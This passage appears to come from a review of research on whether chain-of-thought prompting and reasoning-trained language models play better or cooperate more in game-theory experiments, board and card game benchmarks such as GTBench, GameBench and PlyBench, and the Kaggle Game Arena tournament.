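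Writing an argument for one action may make a model more predictable. In Kim and colleagues' household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's choices varied much less when it wrote thoughts before acting. But reasoning could also let a model work out the correct probability for each action, which it is unlikely to do in a direct answer. It would then still need to choose at random, perhaps by calling a random number generator.

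Thirty trials are too few to tell these possibilities apart. In the game above, an equilibrium player would choose the three rows about 11, 15 and 4 times, and a player choosing uniformly at random would choose each about 10 times. A standard statistical test would miss this difference in roughly four experiments out of ten. To test this properly, researchers would need to collect several hundred choices from the same model with and without written reasoning, then calculate how much an opponent who knew the frequencies could win in each case.

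## Controlled experiments with repeated games and social dilemmas

When the same players meet repeatedly, they can take turns, return favours or punish defections. A language model can also learn about its partner from the history of play, so its written reasoning can draw on more information than in a one-shot game. Yet the experimental results seem to conflict. Prompting GPT-4 to predict its partner's move improved its coordination, while prompting GPT-4o to reason about contributing to a shared fund cut its cooperation by more than half.

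### Taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play many kinds of two-player game for ten rounds each. The models did relatively poorly when the players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. The standard example is Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet.

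| | Player 2 chooses football | Player 2 chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. In a third equilibrium, both players randomise, each choosing their own favourite with probability 10/17. They match only 48 percent of the time and average about 4.1 points a round. People who play the game repeatedly often take turns instead, which gives each an average of 8.5.

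Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the game's two options. The prompt contained the rules, the payoffs and the history, and GPT-4 had to answer with a single token, so this was direct prompting. GPT-4 chose its preferred option in all ten rounds and matched the program in five.

GPT-4 could nevertheless recognise the pattern, but it did not act on it. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 if the prompt presented it as an observer of two other players.

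The researchers therefore tried a prompt they call social chain-of-thought, in which GPT-4 first predicts the other player's move and then chooses its own based on that prediction. With this prompt, GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5. The points in this table follow from the published rates of matching and of choosing football.

| GPT-4 as player 1, with an alternating partner | Rounds matched | GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
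|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 5 of 10 | 50 | 35 |
| Social chain-of-thought | 8 of 10 | 71 | 65 |

The prompt raised both players' payoffs in this pairing, but the evidence is thin because Akata and colleagues set the models to always give their most probable answer, and the rates appear to describe one game of ten rounds. When the roles were reversed, so that the alternating program was player 1, GPT-4 matched the program in only 3 of 10 rounds with the social prompt, compared with 5 under direct prompting. Two copies of GPT-4 with the social prompt matched in every round, but always on football, so player 1 got the better payoff each time.

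In a larger test, Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people to each play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-4, either with or without the social prompt. The participants knew only that their partner might be a person or a machine. In the Battle of the Sexes, they coordinated more often and scored higher with the prompted version. The scores were about 81 times as likely if the prompt had an effect as if it had none.

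In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly with the prompt, but people's scores showed no detectable difference. In other tests of this game, GPT-4 with direct prompting never cooperated again after a single defection. This lowers the joint payoff, but it is consistent with equilibrium play when both players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the final round or, therefore, in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Akata and colleagues ranked the models by each model's own score, and GPT-4 came first.

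The study did not compare the social prompt with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, so it can't show whether GPT-4 improved because it predicted its partner's move or just because it wrote something before choosing. The first explanation is more likely because GPT-4 had earlier failed to use a correct prediction.

Only some later models have GPT-4's problem. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated Battle of the Sexes, while GPT-4o coordinated moderately well. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model tested with a public parameter count, remained mostly uncoordinated.

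### One round of a public goods game

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a common fund. The fund grows, and everyone gets an equal share, whether or not they contributed. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version with four players, who each start with 100 points and either contribute all of them or keep them. The experimenters double the contributions and divide the result equally among the four players.

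A contribution of 100 thus becomes 200 points, of which the contributor gets back 50. The other three players get 50 each.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

In every row, a player finishes with 50 more points by keeping than by contributing, so keeping is always the best response in a single round. But each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total. If all four players keep their points, they finish with 100 each instead of the 200 they would each have if everyone contributed.

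### How reasoning prompts changed GPT-4o's choice

Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play a single round of this game in 100 trials per condition and measured how often it contributed. In the prompt, they didn't tell the model to maximise its own points, and they described the best strategy as uncertain, so contributing wasn't a mistake in the way that a losing move in Nim is.

Without a chain of thought, GPT-4o contributed in 96 trials. The chain-of-thought version required the model to list a fixed number of reasoning steps before choosing. With five or six steps, the contribution rate fell by about 60 percent, and adding more steps did not raise it again. With 15 steps, the model contributed in 33 trials.

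In one trial, the model's chain of thought had five steps. It clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of contributing and of keeping, and compared them. The last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", a goal that was not in the prompt.

In the reflection test, GPT-4o was shown its first answer and told, "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This reduced contributions by 57.7 percent. Unlike in Shinn and colleagues' reflection method, the model had no result from an earlier attempt to learn from. Being asked to answer again may also have suggested that the first answer was wrong, and since the model already contributed 96 percent of the time, it had little room to change except by contributing less. A control that asked for a second answer without mentioning reflection would help separate the effect of reflection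 from the effect of being asked again.

We can use the drop from 96 to 33 percent to calculate who would gain from the chain-of-thought prompt. Suppose four copies of GPT-4o play one round and choose independently at these rates.

| | No copy has the prompt | Only copy A has it | All four have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's average payoff | 196 | 227.5 | 133 |
| Group's average total | 784 | 721 | 532 |

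The prompt benefits a copy when the other three don't have it. When all four have it, each earns about a third less than when none do. GPT-4o's measured rates produce the same reversal as the invented model's did in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

These findings contradict those of Akata and colleagues less directly than they seem to. In the Battle of the Sexes, a player who correctly predicts the other's choice can match it, and both do better. In a one-round public goods game, as in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response is the same whatever a player predicts the others will do.

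### Models trained to reason

Li and Shirado also compared conventional models with reasoning models from the same companies. The table shows how many times each one cooperated in 100 trials, with the conventional model or setting listed first and the reasoning one second.

| Comparison | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
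| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation fell in all eight comparisons. The reasoning models also gave away less in the Dictator Game, in which a player decides how much of 100 points to give to someone else. But the size of the drop varies widely. The Claude comparison is the cleanest test of reasoning itself because the same model plays with its thinking mode off and on, and it shows the smallest change apart from DeepSeek's in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other rows compare models that may differ in more than their reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, defected in 97 of 100 Prisoner's Dilemma trials.

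Other experiments suggest that models can reason well without playing selfishly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a task in which helping others costs nothing and unconditional cooperation beats any attempt to trade. OpenAI's o3 still wrote explicit reasons for withholding help in 39.3 percent of its private thoughts, often about leverage or bargaining positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. In this setting, o3 reasoned poorly, treating a shared task as a negotiation.

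Whether models cooperate can also depend on the rules of the game. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), reasoning models never cooperated when they could not communicate, but coordinated perfectly once they could exchange non-binding messages that did not directly affect payoffs.

### What happens to the group

To see how these differences develop over time, Li and Shirado formed groups of four from every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1 and ran 100 ten-round games with each mix. Each model received the choices and earnings from the previous round but not the number of rounds remaining.

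Groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. These numbers are consistent with counting only the group's gain over a game in which nobody contributes, since each contribution adds 100 points and four players contributing in all ten rounds would add 4,000. If the starting points of each round were also counted, the totals would be about 7,900 and 4,700. The o1 groups would still earn much less, but the gap would shrink from fivefold to less than twofold.

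Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions. Over the ten rounds, GPT-4o contributed less and less, while o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o's contribution rate started at 95 percent and o1's at 20 percent, and the overall rate ended below 50 percent. o1 thus lowered the group's total earnings, even though it earned more than GPT-4o.

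Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, added rewards and punishments. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player first joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions, and then chose how many of 20 tokens to contribute. If N players join a group and player i contributes cᵢ, the payoff from the fund is

πᵢ = (20 − cᵢ) + 1.6 × (c₁ + … + c_N) / N

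With all seven players in one group, a contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the player who gave it, although it adds 0.6 to the group's total. Players in the group with sanctions also had a separate allowance of 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, while each token spent on punishment took away 3. Without punishment, everyone would get 52 tokens a round, including the allowance, if all players contributed fully, and 40 if no one contributed.

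The researchers reported contributions, payoffs and the share of choices that counted as free-riding, which they defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |
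| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |

All four conventional models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. The pattern also held when the researchers changed the rules, though they ran each variation only once. When they raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, Llama-3.3-70B still contributed nearly everything, while o1-mini's average fell to 1.4 tokens.

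However, in the three o3-mini rows, the model contributed more as its reasoning effort increased. The high setting also had only one run, so this is weak evidence against the claim that more reasoning means less cooperation.

Contributions are also a poor measure of joint payoff in this game. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than GPT-4o but earned almost 7 tokens less per round. Punishment seems to be the reason, since each punishment token destroys 4 tokens in total. The payoff formula gives a gain of 0.6 tokens per token contributed, so o3-mini at high effort should have averaged about 47.5 tokens. It averaged only 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished, and it had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards. GPT-4o, which did not punish, earned almost exactly what the formula predicts from its contributions.

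Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked every model to write its reasoning along with each decision, so the study tests the effect of trained reasoning, not of adding a reasoning prompt. Still, GPT-4o gave reasons throughout and never counted as a free-rider, which limits what one can conclude from Li and Shirado. Future rounds, possible rewards and the threat of punishment gave it incentives to contribute that a single anonymous round lacks.

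### How little of this concerns smaller models

The experiments that added a reasoning prompt and measured coordination or contributions used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose sizes are not public. Li and Shirado tested no model known to be small. The smallest model of known size in the free-riding study has 70 billion parameters.

Akata and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B and 13B, but dropped them because the models picked whichever option came first more than 95 percent of the time. The models were prompted directly for one-token answers, so this result doesn't show how they would have played with written reasoning. Reasoning might have reduced the bias, since chain-of-thought weakened a similar one in Llama-3-8B in the one-shot experiments of Herr and colleagues.

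More recent studies include smaller models but often prompt all the models to reason. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested three models of about 14 billion parameters in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with prompts for planning and self-criticism. Two of them, Qwen3 and Phi-4-reasoning, kept cooperating when repeated play was combined with competition between groups. The experiment compared social settings rather than prompts, so it shows that models of this size can sustain cooperation but not that the prompts helped. Similarly, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) used chain-of-thought prompting in all its tests of nine large and small models.

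The most relevant study is *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven open models, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Copies of the same model played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 percent chance of continuing after each round. The prompt told them to maximise their long-term rewards and to reason before choosing. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see and measured how often they cooperated.

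In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as models were shown more past rounds. In the Trust Game, which tests whether players will trust each other to return an investment, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate dropped from 51.2 percent with two past rounds visible to 9.5 percent with 80. This decline lowered its average reward from 8.59 to 5.19. Larger models were also affected. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 92.1 to 20.6 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and even GPT-OSS-120B cooperated consistently only in that game.

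When Liu and colleagues removed the written reasoning, cooperation generally declined more slowly as the history grew. This supports Li and Shirado's finding in a setting where cooperation can also serve a player's own long-term interest. But a model whose cooperation declines more slowly can still cooperate less overall if it starts from a lower rate.

The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than whether it reasons at all. Liu and colleagues found that the models that kept cooperating wrote more about future consequences and less about past moves and risks. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. However, 98 percent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reasoning style.

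For still smaller models, the evidence covers how stable their choices are but not how good they are. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, tested 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters in games that included the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Trust Game. They shifted each model's internal activity in a direction associated with an emotion, such as anger, and measured how much its decisions changed. In 18 of the 23 models, decisions changed more with chain-of-thought prompting than without it.

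Lin and colleagues suggest that a small initial bias can grow as the model builds on its own text. Yet a random change to the activity shifted decisions about as much as an emotional one, so the models are probably sensitive to such changes in general, not to emotion in particular. For most of these very small models, writing out the reasoning made both cooperation and defection easier to disrupt.

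## Tournaments of board, card and bargaining games

In a matrix game, a model chooses among a few actions whose payoffs are in the prompt. In Connect Four or poker, it must repeatedly track a changing situation, find a legal move and judge where that move leads. A tournament measures a prompt's net effect on winning, so if written reasoning improves a model's plans but also leads to more illegal moves, the results can combine both effects. Isolating the prompt's effect requires having the same model play the same opponents with and without it, as two benchmarks from 2024 did.

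### GTBench: ten games with and without written reasoning

*GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had language models play tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Nim, Breakthrough (a race across a board with pawn-like pieces), Kuhn poker (which uses only three cards), Liar's Dice, Pig (a dice game), a blind auction, a negotiation and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The direct prompt asked for an action "without explanation". The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to think about its current situation and write down a thought before its action. Each pair of players completed 50 matches per game, and each player moved first in 25.

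To compare games with different scoring, Duan and colleagues calculated a relative advantage:

relative advantage = (player's total − opponent's total) / (player's total + opponent's total)

In games with a winner, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. In the other games, the totals are the players' rewards. The result lies between −1 and 1. For example, a player who wins 30 of 50 matches and loses 20 has a relative advantage of 0.2. The table shows averages over the ten games against opponents that used the direct prompt.

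| Model | Opponent | Direct prompting | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3-70B | GPT-3.5 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| CodeLlama-34B | GPT-3.5 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| CodeLlama-34B | GPT-4 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Llama-2-70B | GPT-4 | −0.10 | −0.23 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting can help powerful models play better but leads ordinary models into errors. The evidence that it helps powerful models is very weak. If all ten games were win-or-lose contests between equal players, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two such averages by about 0.06. The gains of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B are well below that. Llama-2-70B's loss of 0.13 is about twice that, so it is more likely to be a real effect.

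Parameter count does not explain the pattern. Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B are the same size, yet the prompt clearly hurt only the older one. The two models faced different opponents, however, so the comparison is imperfect. Against an opponent that moved at random, only Mistral-7B-Orca, which has 7 billion parameters, gained substantially from chain-of-thought.

Training also mattered under direct prompting. Against GPT-3.5, CodeLlama-34B scored −0.01, while the larger Llama-2-70B scored −0.20. A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with extra training on program code scored −0.03, about the same as DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model, which scored −0.05.

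The scores probably understate the harm to the two weaker models because Duan and colleagues counted only matches in which every move was legal. In Breakthrough, 89 percent of CodeLlama-34B's matches met this condition with direct prompting, but only 58 percent did with chain-of-thought. For Llama-2-70B, the rate fell from 100 to 64 percent. If each discarded match had counted as a forfeit, CodeLlama could have won at most 58 percent of its chain-of-thought matches. Mistral-7B-Orca, a small model, followed the format well enough to complete all its Breakthrough matches with chain-of-thought.

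The wording of the prompt could also reverse the result. Duan and colleagues tried five other chain-of-thought instructions on GPT-3.5, including "First, provide your thoughts" and a request to think "carefully, logically, and step by step". All five did worse than direct prompting. One, "First, think about your current situation", was almost identical to the start of the main prompt, which had done better than direct prompting by only 0.02. The evidence that chain-of-thought helped GPT-3.5 in these games therefore comes from a single wording.

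### Errors in GPT-4's reasoning

To find out what went wrong, Duan and colleagues read GPT-4's chains of thought from 157 turns against conventional opponents.

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Factual error | 45% |
| Missed an immediate win or loss | 33% |
| Overconfidence | 16% |
| Misread the position | 10% |
| Miscalculation | 10% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some turns must have had more than one error. The term "factual error" is slightly misleading, since it means that the model's plan was reasonable but its action did not fit the plan. In one game of Breakthrough, GPT-4 sensibly planned to stop an attack from the front, but chose a piece at the back that could not get there. Written reasoning can only improve a move if the model acts on it, and here GPT-4 often did not.

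In a published Nim transcript, a model recalled the correct method but lost a winning position through an arithmetic error. In this version, the player who takes the last object loses, but until near the end the right strategy is still to leave a binary total of zero. The piles held 3, 5 and 7 objects, and the model calculated the total as 4 when it was 1. It then took 4 objects from the pile of 5, which left it in a losing position. Taking one object from any pile would have won.

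GPT-4, at least, lost to strong opponents. Most of these used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a conventional method that rates moves by simulating many continuations, with 1,000 simulations here. In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Breakthrough and Nim, every language model scored about −1 against MCTS, whether it used direct prompting, chain-of-thought, a vote among five chains or tree-of-thoughts. In games with more chance or hidden information, most scores were close to zero. Luck narrows the gap between players, so a score near zero in these games is weaker evidence of skill than it would be in a board game.

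### GameBench: a large gain that depends on a few games

Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger benefit in *GAMEBENCH*. They chose nine games for which they knew of no published strategy guides, so the models were less likely to have seen good play described in training. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each played with and without chain-of-thought. The other players included a program that moved at random and one of the benchmark's creators.

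They estimated ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a player with rating a beats one with rating b is

P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-3.5's overall rating from −0.48 to 0.06 and GPT-4's from −0.89 to 0.16. The random player scored −0.50 and the human 1.76. According to these ratings, GPT-4 would beat the random player about 40 percent of the time with direct prompting and 66 percent with chain-of-thought.

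GPT-4 gained almost twice as much as GPT-3.5, mainly because it started lower, and the two models ended up almost level. Costarelli and colleagues suggest a different reason, that GPT-4 is larger and can probably make better use of information in the prompt.

| Game | GPT-3.5, direct → chain-of-thought | GPT-4, direct → chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Air, Land and Sea | 1.26 → 0.03 | −7.38 → 2.13 |
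| Arctic Scavengers | −0.05 → 0.22 | −0.12 → 0.27 |
| Are You the Traitor? | −1.84 → 2.42 | −2.73 → −0.19 |
| Codenames | −2.06 → 0.45 | −0.65 → 2.41 |
| Hive | 1.27 → −0.44 | −1.31 → −1.13 |
| Pit | 0.63 → 0.63 | −4.42 → 0.63 |
| Santorini | −0.01 → 0.53 | −0.08 → −0.53 |
| Two Rooms and a Boom | −2.51 → −2.76 | 0.62 → 1.22 |
| Sea Battle | −0.41 → 0.26 | −1.40 → 0.62 |

GPT-4's rating rose in every game but Santorini. GPT-3.5 improved in five games, got worse in three and stayed the same in Pit. GPT-4's gain was uneven. Its nine changes add up to 22.9 points, and 14.6 of these come from two card games, Pit and Air, Land and Sea. The overall rating is not a simple average across the nine games.

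The −7.38 in Air, Land and Sea also exaggerates the gain. GPT-4 lost every match of that game under direct prompting. A player who always loses has no finite best-fitting rating in the Bradley–Terry model, so the exact value depends on how the researchers' software handles such cases. Costarelli and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low overall rating to losses in every match of Sea Battle, but it scored 0.20 per match there in their table.

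The average score per match is a safer measure, though it still depends on which opponents a model faced. Across the eight games other than Air, Land and Sea, GPT-4's average rises from 0.44 to 0.60 with chain-of-thought. GPT-4 therefore improves even when that game is excluded, though the size of the improvement changes.

Other limitations make it hard to compare the two models in individual games. The researchers collected few matches and distributed them unevenly, with more against the random player, which takes little compute. In Hive, GPT-4 received the position as an image, while GPT-3.5 received a text description. The rating table also includes values for the human in Are You the Traitor? and Two Rooms and a Boom, two games the researchers had asked that person not to play.

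### Why planning by simulation did not do better

Costarelli and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a more elaborate method, reasoning via planning. The model predicts which actions will be available, what the other players will do and what the position will then look like. A tree search uses these predictions to explore possible continuations. It rates them by prompting the model to judge whether an action is good and whether the player will eventually win, and using the probabilities the model gives to its answers.

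GPT-4 had an overall rating of −0.10 with this method, better than with direct prompting but lower than with ordinary chain-of-thought. Its average score per match was slightly higher, at 0.62 against 0.60, but it had scores in only six of the nine games.

The researchers offer two explanations but tested neither. One is that errors accumulate, as they can in a long chain of thought. A conventional MCTS program simulates moves using the game's actual rules, so its simulated positions are always possible. GPT-4 had to predict the positions itself, and each prediction started from the previous one.

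The other explanation is that the search was too shallow. To save money, the researchers limited its depth to 2, which may not be enough to find a plan that ordinary reasoning would miss. A deeper search would cost more and allow more errors to build up, so it would help only if the model predicted positions reliably.

### Small games and current models

These results are now old. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) extended GTBench into a framework called PlyBench and used it to test nine much newer models before trying a memory of past games. The models are grouped into three tiers by general capability, not size. All of them played at high reasoning effort where the provider offered that setting.

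In tic-tac-toe and Nim, a computer can work out every optimal move. Rada and Lisý had each model play 100 games of tic-tac-toe and 100 of Nim against a perfect opponent, and measured how often the model chose an optimal move. They left out positions in which every legal move was optimal.

They also disguised the games to see whether the models relied on familiar positions. In one version of tic-tac-toe, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add to 15 wins. This is the same game because, when the numbers are arranged in a square with rows 2, 7, 6, then 9, 5, 1, then 4, 3, 8, every winning set of three is a row, column or diagonal. Another version added 5 to every number, a third presented the game as a story about crossing a river in three jumps, and the mildest only changed the symbols and left out the game's name.

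| Model | Tier | Tic-tac-toe | Worst disguised version | Nim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Efficient | 88.0% | 78.5% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Efficient | 95.6% | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Efficient | 90.1% | 77.9% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Intermediate | 92.2% | 92.3% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Intermediate | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Intermediate | 94.9% | 72.1% | 100% |
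| GPT-5.4 | Frontier | 98.1% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Frontier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | Frontier | 95.7% | 93.7% | 100% |

The models played Nim better than tic-tac-toe, probably because they could apply the binary rule in Nim, whereas tic-tac-toe requires spotting threats on the board. Even a few mistakes can lose games. GPT-5 nano chose an optimal move 88 percent of the time in tic-tac-toe, but it drew only 76 of its 100 games, lost 22 and forfeited 2.

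Rada and Lisý describe performance as largely unaffected by the disguises, which is true of the frontier models, but four of the six others lost between about 10 and 25 percentage points in their worst version. Picking the worst of four results exaggerates small drops, but not enough to explain the larger ones. The drops did not follow a consistent pattern. When the numbers were increased by 5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose an optimal move 99.1 percent of the time but named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries, so it evidently could play well without saying which game it was playing. In the river story, its rate of optimal moves fell to 70.3 percent.

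Even the cheaper models now play much better than models did in 2024. The models tested in GTBench lost almost every game of tic-tac-toe and Nim to MCTS with 1,000 simulations. Against the same kind of opponent, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite drew 90 of 100 games of tic-tac-toe and won 95 of 100 games of Nim. The player who moves second in Nim can force a win from the starting position, so Gemini's wins when moving first depended on mistakes by MCTS.

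### The same model with more reasoning

Rada and Lisý also varied the reasoning effort of two OpenAI models in tic-tac-toe. This comes closer to isolating the effect of written reasoning than comparing different models does. The table gives the share of optimal moves and the average number of tokens written per move.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 73.1% (1,055 tokens) | 84.3% (3,527 tokens) | 88.0% (7,248 tokens) |
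| GPT-5 mini | 75.8% (351 tokens) | 88.7% (763 tokens) | 92.2% (1,899 tokens) |

Raising reasoning effort from low to high improved GPT-5 nano by 15 percentage points and GPT-5 mini by 16. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, but nano is cheaper and presumably smaller. Nano at medium effort also did better than mini at low effort, so extra reasoning could make up for the difference between the models, though at ten times as many tokens per move.

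Most of the benefit came from the first increase in effort. GPT-5 nano gained 11 points from low to medium effort, using about 2,500 more tokens per move, but only 4 points from medium to high, using about 3,700 more. With 100 games per setting, the second gain could be due to chance.

In these results, two inexpensive models played a simple game better when they reasoned for longer. Both had been trained to reason, and they still did some reasoning at low effort, so the results can't show whether a chain-of-thought prompt would have the same effect on a model without that training.

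### Ten losses out of ten at Connect Four

Connect Four was much harder. Players drop pieces into seven columns and try to line up four. Rada and Lisý tested only the three frontier models. Each model played ten games against a random player and ten against MCTS with 5,000 simulations per move.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 won every game against the random player and lost every game to MCTS. In their losses they made an average of 10.9, 13.9 and 6.2 moves respectively, whereas each side would make at least 20 moves if both played perfectly. The models therefore applied the rules well enough to beat random moves, but fell behind early against an opponent that searched ahead.

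Ten games are enough to show a large gap, though a model that won a quarter of its games would still lose ten in a row about 6 percent of the time. All three were reasoning models, and two were their companies' top models when Rada and Lisý chose them. Neither general capability nor long written reasoning was enough to match a fairly simple search program in these games. MCTS has the advantage of simulating thousands of continuations with the exact rules, which a chain of thought can't do.

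The test does not include the leading models of late 2026. The best evidence on those models comes from a tournament between language models, which can show how much better the new models are than older ones but not whether they would now beat MCTS.

### Kaggle Game Arena: chess, poker and Werewolf

Game Arena is a continuing tournament run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions. Chessdom reported that OpenAI's o3 won Game Arena's first chess exhibition. The exhibition was mainly for spectators. The rankings come from separate matches in which every model plays every other many times, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*.

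*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results in chess, poker and the social game Werewolf for leading models as of February 2026. In chess, each model received the position and the earlier moves but no list of legal moves. It lost the game if it failed to give a legal move in four attempts. Each pair of models played 40 games.

In poker, each pair of models played 20,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers used every deal twice, with the players' seats and cards swapped. They measured winnings in big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The table compares the more expensive and the cheaper model from each of four companies.

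| Model | Chess rating | Big blinds won per 100 hands of poker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 |

The cheaper model did worse in seven of the eight comparisons, but the gap varied widely. In chess, Gemini 3 Flash was almost as strong as Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5 mini was about 400 points below GPT-5.2. The exception was in poker, where Gemini 3 Flash made money and Gemini 3 Pro lost it.

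Strength in one game did not carry over reliably to another. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and was in the top tier in Werewolf, but finished eighth of ten in poker, perhaps partly because it played cautiously. It chose to put money into the pot in 55 percent of hands, compared with 96 percent for GPT-5.2. When it had posted the big blind and its opponent raised, it folded 44 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for GPT-5.2.

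These results don't isolate the effect of a reasoning prompt, because Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran every model at its provider's default settings and gave all models the same prompt in each game. In poker, they instructed the models to play close to equilibrium unless they could exploit the opponent, and to explain their choices in terms such as pot odds. The Werewolf program used reason-and-act prompting. Measuring what these instructions contributed would require a tournament without them.

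### Ten games and 39 models

By November 2026, Game Arena covered ten games, including checkers, Four in a Row (the same game as Connect Four) and bargaining. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, combined 147,015 matches between 39 models into one ranking, giving each game equal weight. Their ratings use the Elo scale familiar from chess, on which a player who is d points ahead has an expected score of

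1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Gemini 4 Carbon led with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. GPT-5.4, one of the three models that lost to MCTS at Connect Four, had 208. That 216-point gap gives Gemini 4 Carbon an expected score of about 78 percent against GPT-5.4 over the ten games.

Within a generation, the cheaper models were usually weaker. GPT-6 Astra had 313 points, GPT-6 Sol 202 and GPT-6 Luna 78, which gives Astra an expected score of about 80 percent against Luna. Newer training could make up for this, and Gemini 3.8 Flash (266) was ahead of the older Gemini 3.1 Pro (228). But it didn't always, since GPT-6 Luna was well behind the older o3 (165). Even within a single product line, Claude Opus 4.7 (122) scored lower than Opus 4.6 (147).

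These differences combine the effects of size, training data, reinforcement learning and default reasoning effort. Game Arena can show that Astra plays better than Luna, but not how much Luna would improve with Astra's training or how much worse Astra would play if it wrote less. More matches would make the ratings more precise but wouldn't separate the causes.

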